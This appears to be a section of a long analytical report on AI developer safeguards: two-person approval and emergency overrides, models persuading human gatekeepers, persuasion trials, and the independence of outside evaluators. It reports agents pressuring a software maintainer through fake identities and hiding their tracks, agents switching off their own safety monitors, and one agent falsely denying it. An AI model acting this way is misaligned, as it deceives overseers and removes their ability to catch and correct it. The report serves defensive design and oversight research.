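Adding a third approver under the same executive barely reduces the risk, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from that executive's orders. Moving one of the two existing approvers out of the executive's reporting line cuts the risk by more than a factor of six without adding anyone. This works only if that approver's job, pay and promotion actually depend on someone else and the approver sees the original evidence. If the approver reads only a summary written by the executive's staff, the executive can still influence both decisions.

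Insiders can also undermine tests of the safeguards. In 2004 the US Energy Department's inspector general found that Wackenhut, the contractor guarding the Y-12 nuclear complex in Tennessee, had cheated in mock attacks for years. Its managers told the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target. The results could affect the company's pay, and it had collected $2.2 million in performance bonuses. An AI developer running unannounced drills would need to keep the schedule from the managers whose teams are tested.

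### RAND's security levels

The protection a developer needs depends on who might try to steal its model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attacker the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort |
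| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies and similar bodies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those bodies |

RAND's advice includes keeping copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems, giving fewer people access to the weights, and running an insider threat program. Reducing access also fits Sagan's argument, since it leaves fewer potential insiders.

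The RAND levels are a useful standard for preventing theft, but they measure only how well a company protects its model weights. The Grok changes and the India test involved no theft of weights, so a company could have met a high level and still had both problems. The levels also don't cover an executive's decision to release a badly tested model. A developer that reports its RAND level should also report who can change a model's instructions, switch off its monitoring or waive its tests, and how many people must agree.

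### The case for an emergency override

Making every safeguard impossible to override would create other dangers. If the second approver is asleep, a faulty monitor might block engineers from closing a security hole that an attacker is using. Someone also had to be able to correct Grok's prompt quickly in May 2025.

Rigid rules can also lead to secret overrides. The design researcher Don Norman called this the dedicated worker problem. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), he observed that when security gets in the way of work, the most committed employees defeat it, for example by propping open a locked door. An official override at least leaves a record. Bunn and Sagan also suggest removing useless rules, and cite one expert's guess that at least 30% of the security rules in any large organization are pointless or harmful. Employees who routinely ignore silly rules may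 stop taking the important ones seriously.

Stopping a model and loosening its restrictions call for different rules. A mistaken stop usually wastes some time and computing, so it makes sense to let any one of several people order it. When OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September 2026, a person with a dependable way to stop the run by hand could have ended it much sooner. A mistaken decision to loosen a restriction may let a model reach outside systems, which nobody can undo. Loosening a restriction should therefore normally require two people who report to different managers.

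In the rare case that one person must loosen a restriction alone, the company can limit what the override allows and make it expire after, say, an hour. The system can immediately notify someone outside that person's reporting line, and a reviewer can ask the next day whether the override was necessary. Expiry keeps an emergency exception from becoming permanent, as long as staff cannot renew it indefinitely. The company should also count how often people use the override. If a team needs it every week, either the restriction is badly designed or the team is working around it, and someone outside the team should find out which.

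## Models that persuade the people who guard them

A gatekeeper is a person whose approval a model needs before it can take or complete a restricted action. Even when two gatekeepers must both approve a request, some of what they know about it will come from the model itself, since they read its answers, its reports on its own work and the reasons it gives for requesting more access. If the model persuades a gatekeeper, she may override a restriction with full authority and good intentions, and the access records will look normal.

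### One person in several layers

Every safety layer depends on people's decisions. Alignment researchers decide whether a strange test result reveals a dangerous tendency or a badly written test, and they may ask the model to explain what it did. Monitoring staff decide whether an alert is genuine. Administrators decide whether to grant a login, a network connection or access to a folder.

These decisions also depend on each other. OpenAI describes a monitor that can pause a long-running session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if she thinks the alarm was false. OpenAI's developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that monitoring can miss problems and advises keeping human approval for consequential actions. If the same user reviews the alerts and approves those actions, she weakens both safeguards when she trusts the model too much.

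Suppose one employee interprets a model's test results, answers alerts about it and grants it access. In each job she misjudges 5% of dangerous cases, independently, so she gets all three wrong in about one case in 8,000. Now suppose that in 1% of dangerous cases the model also convinces her that it is trustworthy, and she then misjudges the case in all three jobs. All three layers now fail together in about one case in 100, which is 80 times as often as without the persuasion.

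Several things have to happen before persuasion leads to harm. The model has to reach a gatekeeper, through a chat or a progress report that she reads. Something then has to persuade her, such as an argument, pressure, or an attachment formed over months of working with the model. She has to approve a request, and her approval has to allow something that containment would otherwise have blocked. A company can interrupt this sequence at any point, but it may be unable to undo what the model does outside the company's systems after the last step. A model with no plan to escape may still start this sequence while trying to finish a task that a restriction is blocking.

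### The AI-box experiments

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, tested his view that a very intelligent AI would talk its way out of confinement. Some people thought developers could safely keep such an AI in sealed hardware if it could communicate only by text with its programmers. Yudkowsky played the AI in a private online chat, and a volunteer who doubted that any AI could persuade him played the gatekeeper. Yudkowsky offered to pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if he did not let the AI out.

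Yudkowsky wrote full rules after those two games. The gatekeeper had to keep talking for at least two hours, but could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The AI player could not offer real money or make real threats. He won only if the gatekeeper knowingly chose to release the AI, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words did not count. Neither player could reveal what happened in the chat unless both agreed.

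Both gatekeepers let him out. He played three more games after people offered him thousands of dollars in stakes, winning the first and losing the other two. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes another game in which the gatekeeper gave in.

Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret so that skeptics could not read them and decide that they would have resisted. But secrecy prevents anyone from checking whether the gatekeepers took their role seriously, or what persuaded them. He fairly called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if the five games had been a random sample, three wins would be compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. If the players reported honestly, the games do show that some people who feel sure they would refuse are wrong.

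The stakes make the results harder to apply to a real company. The gatekeeper who lost the third game later wrote that he had been indifferent to the money and that he doubted Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a strong outside reason to win. A real guard has a much stronger reason to refuse than a small bet. But a bet still gives a player a reason to refuse after the AI has convinced him that release would be right, and a real guard might have no such reason.

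The rules also gave the gatekeeper sole power to release the AI, barred him from consulting anyone, and made him accept whatever test results the AI player described. A developer can change all three conditions. Yudkowsky suggested variants with a committee of gatekeepers but left others to try them.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Twenty years later, a real employee came to believe that a model was sentient after many conversations with it. Blake Lemoine was an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organization, and in 2021 he began testing whether LaMDA, the company's conversational model, used discriminatory or hateful language. He told Google executives that LaMDA was sentient, and they rejected the claim. The Washington Post reported in June 2022 that he had invited a lawyer to represent the model and had spoken to a representative of a congressional committee. Google put him on paid leave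 for breaking its confidentiality policy and fired him that July.

Google said its ethicists and engineers had reviewed his claims and found that the evidence did not support them. It also said that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA, and that the company knew of nobody else who had made such sweeping claims.

Lemoine published a conversation with LaMDA but did not release the model, so his case illustrates contact and attachment without the later steps. There is also no evidence that LaMDA was pursuing a goal when it talked to him. Still, Lemoine was an alignment tester, and his conversations with the model changed what he thought he owed his employer.

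Google's comparison with its other staff is only partly reassuring. If each of 300 employees who talk to a model has a 0.5% chance of taking its side against the company, there is a 78% chance that at least one will. The risk then depends on how much that person can do alone. At Google, the executives who decided what happened to the model did not share the employee's view.

### Persuasion trials in 2025 and 2026

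Researchers have since measured persuasion in controlled trials, mostly on political questions. One 2025 experiment involved 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that, in this experiment, additional training and the instructions given to a model increased its persuasiveness far more than its size did. A developer therefore can't assume that a small model is a weak persuader.

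*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in *Nature* that assigned more than 2,000 people to chatbots favoring Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot, likely Trump voters had moved 3.9 points toward her. The same research team found a much larger effect on a less partisan question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that support among skeptics rose by nearly 15 points when the chatbot argued for the measure. A decision about whether to grant a model access to a folder is probably more like the ballot measure, since few people have a long-standing commitment to one answer.

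Another trial, conducted in August 2025 with 12,988 people, compared chatbots from four developers with 30-to-60-second videos of a human advocate. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average effect of 0.203 scale points for the chatbots and 0.135 for the videos. This is a weak comparison of AI with human persuaders, because an advocate on video cannot respond to a viewer's objections.

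*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much fairer comparison between AI and human persuaders, based on four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

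| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The last row comes from a second experiment, in which 43 of the debaters returned after practicing against the AI that had beaten them. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. In the final experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

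### From paid volunteers to trained staff

What a gatekeeper approves matters more than her opinion of the model. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that measured both opinions and actions, with 14,779 British adults. Talking to an AI about a real petition made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was close to zero, so a model's score on an opinion test may be a poor guide to whether it could persuade a gatekeeper to approve something.

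Signing a petition took a name, an email address and a few clicks. The effect looked smaller when the action cost money. In the first experiment, participants gave only £0.08 more to the organization behind the petition. The two measures are hard to compare directly, but the result fits the common-sense view that people are harder to persuade when they have something to lose. A security engineer who opens a network route could lose her job or harm other companies, so the petition figures probably overstate how easily she could be persuaded.

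A safety specialist's training should also help her resist persuasion, though perhaps not by much. In the debating experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points with people who knew little about the issue and 5.4 with people who knew more. Those issues were in British policy, and a specialist knows far more about models than a well-read voter knows about policy, so her knowledge may help her more.

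Other differences make a gatekeeper easier to persuade than a voter. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* reports that Yale researcher Zhongren Chen and his colleagues concluded that chatbots have little political influence at present because few people want to discuss politics with them. A developer's staff don't have that protection, since reading what models write is part of their job. They may do it every day for months, whereas the petition conversations lasted about seven minutes.

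In the petition experiments, the effect on action was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause. This suggests that the most vulnerable gatekeeper at a company may be one who already wants to say yes, perhaps because a release is due on Friday. A model would not have to change her mind to get her approval. Production pressure and persuasion could then compromise the same decision, and a trial with volunteers who aren't under that pressure would miss the combined effect.

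No published trial appears to have tested a developer's own safety or security staff on realistic access requests. Existing trials show that current models can out-argue skilled people in text, but they do not measure how likely a trained gatekeeper is to give in.

### An agent that put pressure on a software maintainer

In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed a case in which an agent tried to persuade a real gatekeeper. The institute's *Incident Report* covers the hacking test of seven models that Mitchell and Hobbhahn commented on. Agents took 19 actions outside the exercise, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

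In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide whether to accept changes that strangers propose, and used several invented online identities to press one of them to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under another name.

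AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone. It attributes the behavior to persistence on a hard task. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to solve without going beyond the exercise, but agents also went beyond it in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed which networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not explain how they could use the open internet.

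Security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on July 28, and AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. An OpenAI spokesperson told Scientific American that the test conditions "do not reflect ordinary use", and an Anthropic spokesperson called for stronger shared standards for building and securing test environments. AISI is unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. It planned an outside review by METR.

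The maintainer's refusal is encouraging, but it is a single decision. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Open-source maintainers expect proposals from strangers and have good reason to distrust them, whereas an employee who gets a request from her company's own model, on a project her manager assigned, is likely to trust it at first.

Invented identities especially threaten rules that count approvals or opinions. Three supporters of a proposal provide no more evidence than one if the same agent writes for all of them. A company can largely prevent this by accepting approvals only from verified staff accounts, but a public project usually can't.

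### Approval without scrutiny

A model can also get approval without persuading anyone if the gatekeeper doesn't look closely. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output without checking it properly. In a simulated flight task that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick described in 1999, people with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events that it failed to point out, and sometimes followed its advice when their training and other instruments contradicted it. People without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

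Approval fatigue occurs when someone gets so many requests that she starts approving them by habit. If an employee receives 200 requests a day and needs two minutes to check each one, checking them all takes six hours and 40 minutes. If she checks one in five and approves the rest, four out of five dangerous requests will get through, however good her judgment is. If the company can safely let software decide 180 of them, she can check the remaining 20 in 40 minutes.

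An agent can also get approval by repeating a request. If a gatekeeper refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, and each answer is independent of the others, an agent that asks 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one approval. A system that remembers refusals and blocks repeated requests removes this problem, even if the gatekeeper's judgment stays the same.

Two cases at OpenAI in October 2026 went further because the agents never asked for approval. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to keep their monitoring, then interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it.

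In the first case, on October 3, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to build test tasks from employee feedback in Slack, a workplace chat service, and told it not to post messages there. According to *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026), the agent first decided that this instruction did not cover automatic safety alerts. A second agent working under it agreed and warned against silencing the alerts. The first agent then changed its mind and ordered the second to suppress them, which it did. The monitor kept recording, but nobody received its alerts. The first agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

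OpenAI discovered the second case on October 6. A user had asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a software setup from an existing example. Another agent had already told the Astra agent never to disable the monitor. When the Astra agent handed the work to a subordinate agent, it passed on a looser version of that rule, and they removed the monitor to match the example. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, the agent falsely said it had not.

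Neither case received OpenAI's highest severity rating, and no automatic system stopped either run. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) also reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI said the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet. It plans tests to distinguish a model that doesn't understand why monitoring matters from one that tends to evade it.

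The distinction matters for alignment, but monitoring was weaker either way. The decision to weaken it belonged to the researcher and the user, but neither knew there was one to make. The false denial made things worse because the user had asked the right question and could rely only on the agent's answer. A change log that the agent could not edit would have been a better source.

OpenAI has since updated the model that reviews its coding agents' actions to block attempts to disable this monitoring. It also plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of each type of work and to automatically stop any work that doesn't meet this requirement. It would also help to have a rule that an instruction can loosen a safeguard only if it names that safeguard and comes from a person authorized to loosen it.

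### Defenses against persuasion

Two-person control protects against persuasion only if the model can't win over both people in the same way. Suppose a model has a strong case for 10% of its dangerous requests and a weak case for the rest. A strong case persuades 55% of reviewers, and a weak one persuades 5%. On average, a single reviewer approves 10% of the dangerous requests. Two reviewers who read the same case both approve 3.25%, more than three times the 1% expected if their decisions were independent. Eckhardt and Lee used the same calculation for programs that fail on the same difficult inputs.

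As with the copies of Mythos 5, the second reviewer will be more independent if she sees the evidence without the model's argument or her colleague's opinion. But the argument may contain something true and important, so one solution is for her to record a preliminary decision before she reads it. If she then changes her mind, the company knows that the argument changed it and can ask a third person to review the case.

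Using another model as the second reviewer saves time, but models can draw one another into harmful actions, as OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face in July. A reviewing model may also give in to orders it knows are wrong. In the first October case, the subordinate agent gave the right advice and then carried out the opposite order, as a human reviewer might if she reported to the person she was supposed to check.

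Limiting contact reduces persuasion at an earlier stage. In the debating experiments, AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, its effect dropped by 4.2 points, and it did no better than the coached debaters. It was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. A developer could similarly make a model request access on a short form instead of in open conversation. Strict limits are impractical for alignment researchers, who often have to talk to a model at length to study it, but they could do that work without the power to grant the model anything.

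A third defense is an assistant that warns the gatekeeper. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested one in *LLM Wardens* with 120 paid participants, who each made four decisions with the help of an AI. In two of the decisions, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting access to all of the user's personal files. For some participants, a second model read the conversation and sent private warnings they could ignore.

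| | Without the warden | With the warden |
|---|---|---|
| AI with a hidden goal got its way, human participants | 65.4% | 30.4% |
| AI with a hidden goal got its way, simulated participants | 34.7% | 12.3% |

Some participants might have made the choice the AI wanted anyway, so the 65.4% does not measure persuasion alone. The drop is better evidence. It was 39 percentage points in the file-access task, which is the closest of the four to a gatekeeper's job, but only 19 points in a hiring task, where it was not statistically significant. The warden was a weaker model than the one it watched. In the simulations, even wardens no more capable than the simulated person they advised cut the AI's success rate to 13.5%, so a developer may not need a warden as strong as the model it watches. But the simulations are weaker evidence, because Wachowiak and colleagues found that no single simulated participant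 predicted people's choices well.

The warden also made people too suspicious of honest help. When the AI had no hidden goal, participants were 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the appropriate decision. At a company where nearly all requests are harmless, this could be the larger effect. If 10 of 1,000 requests were manipulative, the warden would, at the study's rates, prevent between three and four bad approvals and cause about 85 wrong decisions on harmless requests. The harm may be smaller for access requests, because participants in the file-access task usually offered something narrower, such as a single file, instead of refusing outright. Those 85 delays may be acceptable for requests that could let a model reach the internet. For routine requests, staff would probably learn to ignore the warnings, and approval fatigue would return.

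All of these defenses still leave the decision to a person. For the most dangerous actions, a developer can ensure that nobody who talks to the model can approve them, and can treat unanswered requests as refused. AISI is moving partly in this direction. It now requires staff to justify giving a test internet access, and it is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test.

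## How independent outside checks are, and how much they add

A gatekeeper who reports to a rushed manager may face pressure from both the manager and the model. People outside the company don't have to share its deadlines, so they may catch what its own staff miss or let through. But AI companies call a wide range of outsiders "independent", including some they have invited, equipped and paid.

### Five questions about independence

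A check's independence from the company depends on who pays for it, who grants access, who chooses the questions, who may edit the findings and who can stop a release. Where the company controls any of these, its managers can pass the pressures they face on to the checker. For example, they might hire a more lenient firm next year or leave an awkward topic out of the agreement.

The table applies the questions to five kinds of checker. The last two rows describe the usual arrangement, which varies from one law to another.

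| Checker | Who pays | Who grants access | Who chooses the questions | Who may edit the findings | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety group, such as OpenAI's | The company | The company | The company | The company | The company's leaders, overseen by a board committee |
| Hired evaluator, such as Accenture at Anthropic | The company | The company | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | The company |
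| Unpaid evaluator, such as METR at OpenAI | Donors, with free computing from the company | The company | Both, by agreement | The company may redact | The company |
| Auditor required by law | Usually the company | The law | Mostly the law | The auditor | Usually the company |
| Government regulator with licensing powers | Mostly taxpayers | The law | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

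An internal group depends on the company in every column of the table, but it knows the models best and can act fastest. OpenAI's own safety staff helped hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, which METR had no power to do.

Anthropic's arrangements with evaluators show how hard it is to get all five answers right. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Four weeks earlier, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm, would work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic has said pooled or government funding would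 be better. Accenture earns most of its money elsewhere, so losing Anthropic as a client would not ruin it. But Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

Government testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute don't rely on AI companies for money, but they usually need a company's permission to test its unreleased models. They can also share the industry's bad habits, as the institute found when agents went beyond the limits of its own hacking test.

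Independent checks also add little without expertise. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. If it has, the same tests could mislead outside evaluators as well as the company's own.

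### When a weaker outside layer helps more

An outside check can fail more often than an in-house one and still add more protection. In the calm-and-pressured company, two in-house layers fail together 2% of the time. Adding a third in-house layer that fails 10% of the time overall reduces the rate at which all three fail together to 0.55%. Adding instead an outside layer that fails 20% of the time, whether the company is calm or pressured, reduces it to 0.4%. The outside layer adds more protection because it fails less often than the in-house layer under pressure, when most joint failures happen. It is the better choice if it fails less than 27.5% of the time.

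This advantage disappears if a company under pressure can limit the outsider's access. In a rushed week, managers may postpone a visit or share fewer records, and may have a plausible reason each time.

| Third layer | Fails in calm periods | Fails under pressure | All three layers fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | 5% | 30% | 0.55% |
| Outside, with full access | 20% | 20% | 0.40% |
| Outside, with slightly less access under pressure | 20% | 30% | 0.58% |
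| Outside, with much less access under pressure | 20% | 50% | 0.94% |
| Outside, shut out under pressure | 20% | 100% | 1.84% |

The outside layer loses its advantage once restrictions push its failure rate in pressured periods above about 28%. An evaluator who can visit only in calm periods barely lowers the joint failure rate, which would be 2% without her. Visiting only in pressured periods would lower it to 0.56%. An evaluator with limited time should therefore visit in the weeks before a release, even though the company will least want a visitor then.

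Managers can also weaken an outside layer by ignoring its findings. Suppose an evaluator with full access detects 80% of problems, but executives under pressure act on only half of the findings. The layer then fails 60% of the time under pressure, and all three layers fail together 1.12% of the time, about twice as often as if the third layer were also in-house.

These figures assume that the outsider has no other weakness in common with the company's staff, such as a flawed test.

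### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is a useful case because Wijk and colleagues published most of the terms they worked under.

| Term | What OpenAI and the investigators agreed or did |
|---|---|
| Time on site | Six days over three visits, after an original plan for two days |
| Period covered | June 26 to July 13, chosen by OpenAI; nearly all the records dated from July 7 or later |
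| Questions | Seven, including one that OpenAI asked them to add |
| Payment | None, but OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of free model use |
| Redaction | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol for analysis; no access to the research model behind about 95% of the agents |

The investigators could not use the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could not retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask the company for more. They also spoke with nine of its researchers. OpenAI limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased the rest.

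Critics said that OpenAI had given the three investigators too little time and too narrow a task. The agents' activity began before the period under study and continued after it, when the agents compromised OpenAI's own network. Some critics also refused to call the investigation independent, because OpenAI could edit the investigators' report and decide whether to invite them back.

The investigators partly conceded this last point. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and wrote that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They still stood by their main conclusions. A company's power over future access can therefore affect a report even if the company deletes nothing important from it.

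OpenAI gave the investigators more access during the investigation. At first they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. After they reported gaps, OpenAI provided an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts and raised the limit on how fast they could analyze them. The investigators then traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. From the example above, we would expect a company to restrict access during a crisis; OpenAI widened it, but the decision was still OpenAI's to make.

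Relying on an OpenAI model for the analysis was a more serious weakness. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code and described the change as harmless. The model's summary didn't make the deception clear. When the investigators had a second copy of the model review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behavior sound too worrying. The investigators found no specific evidence that either copy had lied.

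Even so, the investigation produced important findings. Its account of the agents' main motive differed from OpenAI's first explanation, and it documented the agents' attempts to fake records. It also showed how they organized themselves. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Others recruited agents that had little computing allowance left and pressed these recruits to try experiments that could make them fail their own tasks.

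The agreement barred Wijk and colleagues from assessing the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation, or its planned repairs. These are the most important topics for understanding shared organizational causes. The public therefore has no independent account of why staff let the test continue after the June alert.

METR had described a fuller investigation the day before it reached the agreement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR said outsiders should be able to run the models involved, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behavior. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, and METR accepted that a narrower one could provide basic facts sooner. At OpenAI, METR got the interviews and many transcripts but could not run the main model or study how training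 had shaped it.

### What Anthropic let METR publish

METR's terms with Anthropic changed during 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came under the older terms, which let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

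In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its offices and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a veto. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can still require certain sensitive findings to be redacted.

Those redaction rights mattered in November, when METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR had interviewed staff and studied internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as it had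 between March 2024 and October 2025.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic describes the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable because publishing faster training methods could intensify the race that weakens safety work. But the redactions mean that readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR was able to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

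In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for the access but regretted that it had redacted the analysis of what might slow progress. He suggested that Congress subpoena the full report. With a subpoena, the company would no longer decide who could see the evidence.

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version of its report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a factor of two, and said that this was more likely too high than too low but that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it omitted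 how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was about it.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the company had plausibly already crossed its own early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based that judgment on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The timing does not prove that METR changed Anthropic's mind.

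METR is also willing to criticize companies that give it access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a staff survey with too few participants and badly framed questions. But METR has acknowledged that its practices in an earlier pilot review at Anthropic would not withstand a developer trying to game the process.

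Using METR across the industry also carries risks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the same pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Working with four developers lets METR compare them and notice problems that one company alone might think unusual. But a blind spot in METR's methods could affect all four, much as Irregular's mistake did. Each evaluator with employee-like access is also another potential insider threat.

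### How Boeing's regulator lost its independence

Unlike METR, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had public funding, legal access, and the power to stop airlines from flying any new type of aircraft it had not approved. It still approved Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

Barkett and colleagues trace the design to competition with Airbus. Boeing modified the existing 737 because this was faster and cheaper than building a new aircraft and let airlines avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots. The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push its nose down. During development, Boeing gave the software more authority and let it act on readings from a single sensor. In both crashes, that sensor gave false readings and the pilots could not overcome the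 software.

The FAA had delegated much of the safety analysis of Boeing's design to Boeing employees who acted as the agency's representatives. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's own engineers when they raised concerns. Barkett and colleagues argue that decades of mostly successful cooperation had led the agency to trust Boeing instead of checking its work.

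The FAA delegated certification work to Boeing partly because Boeing understood its aircraft better than anyone else. AI regulators face the same difficulty, since most of the expertise needed to evaluate advanced models comes from building them. Evaluators embedded at Anthropic avoid part of the problem because they work for an outside organization. But they could still come to trust the Anthropic staff they see every day, and rotating evaluators regularly would help prevent that.

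Barkett and colleagues recommend evaluators who don't depend on developers for access or money and can publish their own findings. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents independently of both the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings in full. A similar board for AI could have investigated why OpenAI staff let the June alert pass. But the NTSB can only recommend changes and usually investigates after an accident, so an AI equivalent would not replace someone with the power to stop a dangerous test.

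### NASA's attempt to restore independence after Columbia

NASA tried to make its safety checks more independent after the shuttle Columbia broke apart in February 2003, killing seven astronauts. In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called for a technical authority with no responsibility for schedules or costs. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and only the authority could waive technical requirements. The board also wanted headquarters to control and fund the shuttle's safety organization.

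NASA set up an engineering and safety center in 2003 that could carry out its own tests and analysis. NASA then appointed independent technical authorities, but in 2006 it put them under the directors of its field centers. Those directors did not run the shuttle program, but they were closer to it than the separate authority proposed by the board would have been.

Independent checks had not solved the technical problem. On the first flight after the accident, in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off the fuel tank despite more than two years of work. It missed the shuttle, but NASA did not fly the shuttle again for almost a year.

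Before the next launch, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended waiting because more foam might come loose. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, heard their objections but decided to launch, and the shuttle returned safely. The two officials had not appealed his decision, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged.

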